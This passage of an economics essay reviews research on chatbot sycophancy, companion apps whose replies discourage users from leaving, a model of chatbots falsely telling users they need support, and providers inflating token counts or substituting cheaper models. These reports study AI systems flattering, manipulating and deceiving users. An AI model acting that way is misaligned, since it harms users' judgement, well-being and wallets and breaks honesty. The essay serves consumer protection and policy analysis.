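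*Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations that might weaken their control over their own beliefs or actions than to conversations in general. A company that trained on these ratings could therefore make such conversations more common.

### When the user is in the wrong

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure seems to be an average gap in percentage points, because the human rate was zero on some of the material, such as 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of those posts.

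The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, comparing a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved of the user's actions. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat.

People who discussed a real conflict with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger for imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person, half of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

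Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

Participants also rated the two chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). One reason may be that the models rarely said outright that a user was right. When someone admitted to deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, one model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

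Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that participants who were told a reply came from an AI and not a person trusted it less, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much.

### When flattery comes with information

Conlon and Schwardmann found that a flattering chatbot can make people's choices less one-sided. Each participant made ten of the experiment's 30 decisions, such as how much to invest or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT, or talked with a version instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

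The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict this result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

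The likely explanation is that even a biased set of arguments can contain something new. Someone leaning towards a risky investment has probably thought of several reasons to make it, so five more may add little, but three reasons against it may include one she had missed. Participants were also more accurate on questions with a correct answer, which supports this explanation.

The standard chatbot seemed to push people further in their initial direction on only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one borderline result like this could easily be chance, but this was also the task most like shopping.

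The more flattering version raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%. Participants who used it made about the same choices as they would have with no chatbot, so the extra flattery cancelled most of the effect of the advice. They rated this version less useful by 0.07 points on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are very small, but they give a company no reason to add more flattery.

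### Why the experiments disagree

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, so their results don't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared flattery with having no chatbot.

Comparing a flattering chatbot with a neutral one helps separate the effects of flattery from those of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, in an experiment with 1,099 people. Their neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing the other person's side. Criticism may therefore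 explain part of what Cheng and colleagues found. But Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral answers as approval, so neutrality may also reassure someone who is in the wrong.

| | Flattery compared with | Subject | Which chatbot users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproval | Real and imagined conflicts | The flattering one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot, and stronger flattery | 30 decisions, many with money at stake | The standard one, slightly |
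| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging chatbots | Personal dilemmas | The flattering one, by a small majority |

How much people want flattery also depends on the subject. Few take pride in how they divide money between two investments, but many want to hear that they were right in a quarrel. Chatbots may also flatter more on personal subjects. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Users argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they argued.

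The studies also measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions, while Cheng and colleagues mostly asked people how they felt and what they intended to do. Someone who feels more justified may still apologise. The letters are closer to actual behaviour, though, and they showed a large difference.

The results on what users want are easier to reconcile, because both studies included a chatbot about as flattering as those on the market. People preferred it to a disapproving chatbot in one study and to a more flattering one in the other. Both results fit what Yu and Rau (2026) found in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. As validation increased across five levels, people's trust in the AI and their opinion of its competence rose and then fell.

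### What competition rewards

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a company whose chatbot criticised users would lose them to a rival whose chatbot took their side. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that a company would gain nothing by flattering users more than its rivals already do. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but this imbalance showed no clear upward trend over time, so companies may already have found the amount of flattery that users like best.

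That amount can still be bad for users. Suppose companies can choose among four styles of chatbot, and users judge each by how valuable it seems:

| Style | What it seems worth a month | What it is worth a month |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $20 | $20 |
| Warm | $24 | $21 |
| Flattering | $26 | $17 |
| Fawning | $22 | $12 |

Competing companies all offer the flattering chatbot, because users would switch to it from any other. None offers the fawning one, so a researcher who tracked the market would see no rise in flattery. But each user is $4 a month worse off than with the warm chatbot.

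Some users do know what they are choosing. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. These users tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so they weren't simply mistaking warmth for good advice.

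Users of flattering chatbots may miss a harm that comes later. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference is small, but a user who becomes less satisfied is unlikely to connect the change with her chatbot.

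The other 45% wanted to continue with the neutral or challenging chatbot. A rival could win them over by offering candour, without having to teach anyone about flattery. Established companies can also serve them by adding a setting. By late 2025, OpenAI let users choose personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". The curse of debiasing is weaker here than in the hotel example, because a subscriber who asks for candour pays the same fee as everyone else. But a setting doesn't help people who like the flattery and are unaware of its effects.

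Companies sometimes reduce flattery even though users like it. Anthropic trained its newer models on made-up conversations in which people argue about their relationships. In difficult tests on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the previous version, though Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

OpenAI has also faced pressure to make ChatGPT more validating. Its GPT-5 model, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was colder. By November OpenAI faced five lawsuits over users' deaths, which gave it a strong reason to be careful. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

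### Why a warning may not be enough

Flattery is more dangerous when the chatbot also controls what evidence the user sees. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "each number goes up by two" might then see 8, 10, 12, which fits her guess and so doesn't show her that it is wrong.

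When an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot chose the examples, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also made people more confident. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants probably did better because they had a full description of each problem and didn't depend on the chatbot for the facts.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a perfectly logical user could protect herself from a flattering chatbot. In their model, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts out thinking "safe" and "dangerous" are equally likely. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and tells her about one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. When the chatbot flatters her, it picks whatever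 best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may make something up.

The user updates her belief by the rules of probability. If she trusts the chatbot, one supporting fact moves her from 50% to 60% confidence. Once she has heard 12 more facts on one side than on the other, she is more than 99% sure. If the chatbot always flatters her, she tends to end up believing whichever opinion she happens to state first, and half of such users become 99% sure of something false.

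Stopping the chatbot from making things up reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If the user wrongly says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot would give her a supporting fact 40% of the time. A truthful but flattering chatbot can do so 64% of the time, because it fails only when both of the facts it can choose from point the other way (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%). Each supporting fact makes her more likely to repeat the false opinion in the next round.

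Chandra and colleagues then told the user exactly how the chatbot might flatter her, but not how often it did. This greatly reduced the share of users who became 99% sure of something false, to roughly 1.5% or less. But if the chatbot could make things up and flattered her in 10 to 50% of its answers, the share was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. She had to work out from the conversation itself whether a run of agreeable answers meant that she was right or that the chatbot was flattering her.

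When the chatbot could make things up, very frequent flattery was easier to detect and misled fewer informed users. When it used only true facts, more frequent flattery misled more informed users. Flattery with true facts also misled informed users more than flattery with invented ones, probably because it gives them fewer signs that they are being flattered. A company would therefore be hardest to catch if its chatbot flattered users with true facts.

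A general warning that chatbots may flatter people would tell users about as much as the informed user in this model knows. It should help, but real people reason less well than the model's user does. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but kept spiralling. Other users notice flattery and enjoy it.

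The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it gives the user no other source of information, while a real person can ask a doctor or a friend. More specific disclosure might also help. If a company published how often its chatbot flatters people on each subject, as Anthropic has done for Claude, users wouldn't have to guess the rate from their own conversations.

Users can also ask for criticism. The Stanford researchers found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. This takes even less effort than asking a travel assistant for the cheapest acceptable flight, but it helps only users who already suspect they might be wrong. A company could build a similar instruction into the chatbot, which would also reach users who never think to ask.

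## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

A companion app offers conversation with an artificial character that plays a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are among the best known. The user enjoys the conversation now, and any loss of sleep, work or time with other people comes later. As with gambling, theory predicts that firms will charge little to start and earn their money from use, because naive customers use the product more than they expected to.

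Suppose each minute of evening chat causes the user 8 cents' worth of trouble the next day. The first minute is worth 12 cents to her, and each further minute is worth a tenth of a cent less. In the morning, she wants to chat for 40 minutes that evening, because by then the value of a minute will have fallen to 8 cents. But if her β is 0.75, the next day's 8 cents of trouble feel like 6 cents while she is chatting, so she chats for 60 minutes. If she believes her β is 0.85, she expects to chat for 52 minutes.

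She therefore chats for 20 minutes longer than she would have liked, though she expects to go over by only 12. Telling her how long she usually chats would correct her forecast, but she wouldn't chat any less unless she used the information beforehand to set a limit or delete the app.

### How much phone use people would rather avoid

The best measurements of this problem come from social media. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks in 2020, they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour of use they gave up. This reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit.

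The researchers also let some participants set daily time limits that they usually couldn't override immediately. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants valued three more weeks of access to the limits at $4.20 on average.

Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. Participants underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Most of them knew roughly how much they would use their phones and still used them more than they wanted to. The researchers had reminded them of their recent use before asking, so people without a reminder might predict less well.

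Many participants were far from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day to use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The estimated average loss is $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year. People can lose this much through overuse and still gain from social media overall.

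Leaving a companion app may be easier than leaving social media because the user doesn't lose touch with friends who are still on the app, but it may also be harder if she is attached to a character that she can't take to a rival. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted as if they were grieving.

### What the apps reply to a goodbye

People often tell a companion app that they are leaving, so the app can detect the moment they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a companion app for well-being, and in 23.2% of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In the longest conversations, the share was above half.

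The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across those five apps. Flourish gave no manipulative replies.

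The researchers then tried five kinds of manipulative reply on 1,161 people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. Participants said goodbye when told to, read the reply, and could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in an imagined conversation and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
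|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that she is leaving already | 34.2% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs her | 21.1% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Another 3.2% of manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiments did not test. The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies fitted more than one category.

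De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased engagement up to 14-fold. That figure is for the number of messages people sent when the companion said it had one more thing to say, and it is large mainly because people sent almost no messages after a neutral reply. The time they spent chatting increased by about 80 seconds. A further experiment with 1,160 people found the same effect whether they had chatted for five minutes or 15, so it doesn't require a long relationship.

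Participants' ratings suggest that they stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than because they enjoyed the conversation. Curiosity explained much of the effect of replies that mentioned "one more thing". Angrier participants sent more messages but didn't stay longer, since they tended to write short protests. Three quarters of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

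The participants were completing a paid task and had no outside reason to leave, such as bedtime, so they may have found it easier to stay than ordinary users would. They had also talked to the companion for only a few minutes. Someone who had talked to it every night for a year might find it harder to ignore a plea not to leave.

The replies exploit different weaknesses. A user who stays to hear "one more thing" may falsely believe that the companion already has something to tell her, although the model normally writes the message only after she asks for it. She could learn to ignore such offers. But someone who answers a needy reply out of politeness may already know that software doesn't get lonely.

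### Why the risk of losing customers may not stop it

Manipulative replies can also drive customers away. When the companion grabbed the user's arm or said it needed the user, people were more inclined to quit, warn others and hold the company legally responsible. When it demanded an answer, they were more inclined to quit and complain. When it objected that the user was leaving already, they were only more inclined to hold the company legally responsible.

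Promising one more thing raised none of these risks, even though it kept people longest. A company that tested its replies would therefore have reason to drop the possessive ones and keep the one that provokes curiosity. However, the experiment measured what people said about a fictional company, not whether anyone cancelled.

The most effective kind of reply was among the less common ones the apps actually sent, so companies don't seem to have chosen the replies carefully to maximise use. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers wrote the tactics into the models' instructions or the models picked them up in training. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Some users may have picked a jealous character because they enjoy the drama.

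Revenue may still matter. All five apps that gave manipulative replies sold premium features, and three of them showed ads, while Flourish did neither. But Flourish is also designed for mental health and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, so one comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

A rival could attract people who know they chat too long by offering a companion that says goodbye and enforces a time limit. The phone experiment suggests that many people already know they need limits, so the rival would not have to teach them that. But it would earn less from ads, so it would probably have to charge a subscription. Users who don't expect to chat too long would see only that its app costs more.

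Teaching people to recognise the tactic might also help, though a company that makes money from longer chats has no reason to do so. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary of a later talk, De Freitas (2026) says that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

### When the chatbot says you need it

A companion could also keep a user chatting by telling her that she is worse off than she is. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models a chatbot that knows whether the user needs emotional support, while she knows only the probability p that she does. She wants to chat if she needs support and do something else if she doesn't. Let x be the lowest probability of needing support at which she is willing to chat. If p is below x, she won't chat unless something raises her estimate to at least x.

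The company earns money whenever she chats. Its most profitable strategy is to have the chatbot tell her she needs support every time she does, and also to tell her so on a fraction

τ = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − x)/x]

of the occasions when she doesn't. If it misled her more often than this, she would stop believing it.

Suppose she needs support on 30 evenings out of 100 and chats when she thinks the chance that she needs it is at least 50%. Each correct choice is worth $1 to her. The formula gives τ = 3/7, so the chatbot tells her she needs support on all 30 evenings when she does and on 30 of the 70 when she doesn't. The message is true half the times it is sent, which is just enough to persuade her to chat.

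| | Evenings spent chatting | Value of her choices |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0 | $70 |
| Honest chatbot | 30 | $100 |
| Misleading chatbot, and she knows how often it misleads | 60 | $70 |
| Misleading chatbot, and she thinks it misleads half as often as it does | 90 | $40 |
| Misleading chatbot, and she believes every message | 100 | $30 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can gain engagement by deceiving users without making them worse off. In the example, a user who understands the strategy gets $70 with or without the chatbot. But they treat a truthful chatbot as if it were no use to her. Under their own payoffs, a truthful chatbot would give her $100, so the deception costs her the full $30 she could have gained from the product.

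Even the weaker claim, that she is no worse off than she would be without the chatbot, depends on her knowing how often it misleads her. Pahuja and colleagues don't model a naive user, but their payoffs imply what would happen to one. If she believes every message, the company has no reason to limit how often the chatbot misleads her. The chatbot can tell her every evening that she needs support, and she ends up $40 worse off than if she had never downloaded it.

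A real user who heard this every evening might grow suspicious, but she might also conclude that she is less well than she thought. Once she believes her chance of needing support is above 50%, she will chat every evening without further persuasion.

In the model, users are harder to mislead if they have some sense of their own mood. If a user judges her mood correctly 75% of the time, and the company wants its messages to persuade her even when she feels fine, the chatbot can mislead her on only 10 good evenings instead of 30. Pahuja and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging self-awareness. However, self-awareness protects only users who already suspect that the chatbot exaggerates. A user who thinks the chatbot is always right will trust it over her own feelings.

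This is all theoretical, and Pahuja and colleagues present no evidence that a real companion follows such a strategy. As with flattery, a general warning might not be enough to protect users, because in the example a user who underestimates how often the chatbot exaggerates still does worse than she would without the chatbot.

### What weeks of use do to people

If companion apps make users lonelier, users might not realize that the app is the cause. Trials lasting a few weeks have not found large average harms, but they have found less benefit than a user might expect.

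UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. A student who chooses a chatbot because it is easier might feel better after each chat and never learn that texting another student would have helped more.

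*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting with Replika to three weeks of word games and found no significant difference in people's social health. Companions also aren't necessarily more addictive than other pastimes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial with 183 people that used the same kind of comparison, in which a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. But researchers chose the activity for these participants, who may be less drawn to companions than people who seek them out.

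The way an AI treats its users seems to affect how much they want AI companionship. The trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI tried to build a relationship with its users. Repeated conversations with a relationship-seeking AI raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 percentage points. The effect was greatest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking, so a company could increase demand without making its companion extremely clingy. A single conversation had no significant effect a month later.

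*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people in which those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, partly because these users had less contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the study did not assign anyone to use the app.

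*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, though mostly about practical uses of AI. In this trial, 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break modestly reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so some may have asked other people for help instead of a chatbot. A similar trial with regular companion users could show whether heavy use harms them. If researchers also asked these users beforehand to predict how long they would chat and how they would feel, the trial could show how naive they are.

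### Rules about companions

Karpas (2026) reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that American state legislators introduced hundreds of chatbot safety bills in two years, most of which rely on reminding people that they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how people respond.

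New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires apps to notify users that they are not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation, though it need not appear there more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Most adults already know they are talking to an AI, and the notice doesn't cover how long they will stay, whether the app is trying to delay them or how the company makes money. The law also requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, which may protect people whatever they believe.

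California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that the companion is an AI only if a reasonable person might think it was human. Users whom the company knows to be minors must also get a reminder every three hours to take a break. This could interrupt a very long session, but a user whom the companion keeps talking for an extra minute and a half at bedtime would probably never see it. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier draft that companies take steps against features that encourage more use. The final law also requires a suicide-prevention protocol and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

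In September 2025, the FTC began an inquiry by ordering seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry could reveal whether companies measure what happens after a user says goodbye, which outsiders can't learn from the companion's replies alone. It does not itself correct users' beliefs or restrict companies' conduct.

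Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It usually is obvious on a companion app, so the rule will rarely correct a mistake there. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability in harmful ways.

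The ban on manipulation could apply even when users know they are talking to software. De Freitas and colleagues think the goodbye tactics fit the Act's concerns about manipulation. Significant harm would be hard to prove, however. Eighty extra seconds in one evening would hardly qualify, and the trials so far don't show how much harm months of such delays cause.

A rule that dealt directly with overuse would require less effort from users. Allcott and colleagues suggest that governments could require apps to prompt people to set time limits, or to start with default limits that people can change. They also describe limits that users can override only after waiting two, five or 20 minutes, by which time the temptation may have faded. Users can immediately override most of the limits built into phones.

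A ban on replies that discourage users from leaving after they say goodbye would be narrower and would not require proof of long-term harm. Regulators could check compliance by opening new accounts, saying goodbye and reading the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. They would still have to decide what to do about users who had asked for a possessive character.

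## Token bills and substituted models

Unlike subscribers on flat monthly plans, companies that build software on an AI model usually pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Providers charge more for output than for input, the text the customer sends. For GPT-5, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. The customer usually sees a summary at most, but pays for all the reasoning as output. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a model produced a 326-token answer after 2,624 tokens of reasoning. At $10 per million tokens, the answer alone would cost a third of a cent, and the whole output about 3 cents. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared many models and tasks and found that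 reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost.

A customer who compares models only by their headline price, which is the price per token, can choose badly. In tests reported in *OckBench* (2025), a small model used an average of 116,200 tokens and solved 21.5% of the problems, while a much larger model from the same family used 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%. Even at a quarter of the larger model's price per token, the small one would cost more. Default settings matter too. When a customer doesn't specify how much a model should reason, the default behavior varies even between models from the same company, according to *The Price of Thinking* (2026).

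A sophisticated customer can deal with this by running the same tasks on several models and comparing the total bills. But she still can't see whether a model produced the tokens on her bill, needed them, or was the model she ordered. Hotel guests who know about expensive extras can avoid them, but a customer who knows exactly how a provider could cheat her may still have no easy way to prevent it. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't easily check its quality or quantity even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example.

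Unlike informed hotel guests, informed AI customers can't get a better deal from a dishonest provider, so they would switch to an honest rival if they could recognise one. Recognising one is difficult because a dishonest provider can make the same promises.

### One word, two prices

A model can write the same text with different tokens. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that answers "Damascus" using two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

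Competition can make overreporting tokens more tempting. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens. A rival offers the same model for $8 per million but reports 25% more tokens than the model produced. Both collect $10 for every million tokens produced, but the rival looks 20% cheaper.

One possible remedy is to make providers publish the probability the model gave to each token. Many services let a model choose only from the most likely next tokens, such as those that together make up 95% of the probability, so a customer could challenge any token outside that group. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that would survive such a challenge is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case.

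A provider can still overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is believable, and reports the true tokens if it isn't. They tested it on several open models set to write more randomly than usual, as people sometimes do for creative writing. With one small Llama model, the program raised the number of billed tokens by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from the top 99% of the probability. The increase fell to 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%. Publishing probabilities can therefore make overcharging much less profitable, but doesn't eliminate it.

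Charging by the character instead of the token would remove a provider's incentive to misreport tokens. Each character is also a token, so a provider can always report a word one letter at a time. The provider gains by splitting a longer token if its letters cost more separately, and by reporting letters as one token if they cost less. The incentive disappears only if each token costs as much as the characters in it. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove this for all pricing schemes that add up the prices of the individual tokens. If every character costs the same, the result is a single price per character.

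A provider that charges $10 per million tokens, and whose tokens average four characters, could instead charge $2.50 per million characters. Customers could check the count with a word processor. The provider would earn the same on average but lose money on some answers, particularly in languages with fewer characters per token.

This solves only part of the problem. Customers can't count the characters in reasoning they never see, and a provider can still earn more by making answers longer. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show an example in which one hidden instruction made an answer more than 13 times as long while keeping it useful. They then tested 15 services that resell access to models and found signs that seven were deliberately lengthening answers. The researchers couldn't see how the services were set up, so they don't treat these signs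 as proof.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* shows that providers have an incentive to miscount tokens and a workable method for doing so. It does not show that OpenAI, Google or any other named company does this. A company that did would be breaking its own terms of service.

### Resellers that serve a different model

The evidence about which model customers get is more direct, at least for unofficial resellers. These businesses sell access to well-known models, often in countries such as China where the developers don't sell it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves.

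The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. They sent every service a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with a database of answers from known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. The method was right 96% of the time when the researchers tried it on models whose identity they knew.

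Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like downgrades. They matched a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and the method may have confused similar models. Others are harder to explain innocently. At two of the three resellers, "GPT-5" answered like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download for free.

Zhang and colleagues describe three pricing patterns, with an example of each:

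| Pricing pattern | Advertised model | Answers matched | Price compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large premium | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 7 times as high |
| Official price | GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | The same |
| Small markup | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 9% higher |

Across the 24 cases, price didn't predict how far a model's accuracy fell below the official version's, though a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship.

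Passing an identity test doesn't guarantee good service. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google. The resellers may have switched off its reasoning to save money. If a model fails the test, the reseller may not have meant to deceive anyone, since its own supplier may have cheated it.

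Substitution may also occur at gateways, which let customers use many companies' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026). Their method recognised GPT-5 in 97% of answers that came directly from OpenAI, and in 13% to 97% of answers from each of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5. The researchers found no disclosure of substitution in the gateways' documents.

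Most of the gateways' bills for GPT-4o matched their published prices, but one gateway overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%. A third gateway's bill exactly matched its published prices, but it reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI did for almost the same amount of input. It may have lengthened the answers, used another model or overcounted the tokens, and a customer couldn't tell which from the bill.

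### When the official service switches models

Official services also move users between models, sometimes openly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it announced that ChatGPT would choose automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons, and that users who reached their limit would get a smaller version. The next day, Sam Altman said the switching system had been broken for part of launch day and that this had made GPT-5 seem less capable. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

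In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that three bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One of them sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to wrongly configured servers, affecting 16% of all Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of high demand.

Neither case shows a company secretly substituting a cheaper model to save money, but in both, customers had to rely on the company's own explanation. The audits of resellers and gateways can't show whether a company did this, because they use the official service as their baseline, and that baseline would change if the official model did.

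The incentive also depends on how the customer pays. A company paid per token earns more from longer output, while one paid a flat fee keeps more of it by using a cheaper model. A system that chose the cheaper model slightly too often would save the company money on every flat-fee subscriber, and subscribers would have trouble noticing from any single answer. Developers can often request a dated version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which commits the provider to a particular model, though they still have to trust that they get it.

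### Checking the count and the model

Customers need a way to check token counts. Providers already report them, so a rule requiring itemised bills would add little. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents an audit that detected several kinds of false token splitting after about 70 answers, while wrongly flagging an honest provider less than 5% of the time. The auditor needs the model's probabilities, so it can easily check an open model but can check a private one only if the provider cooperates or the law requires access.

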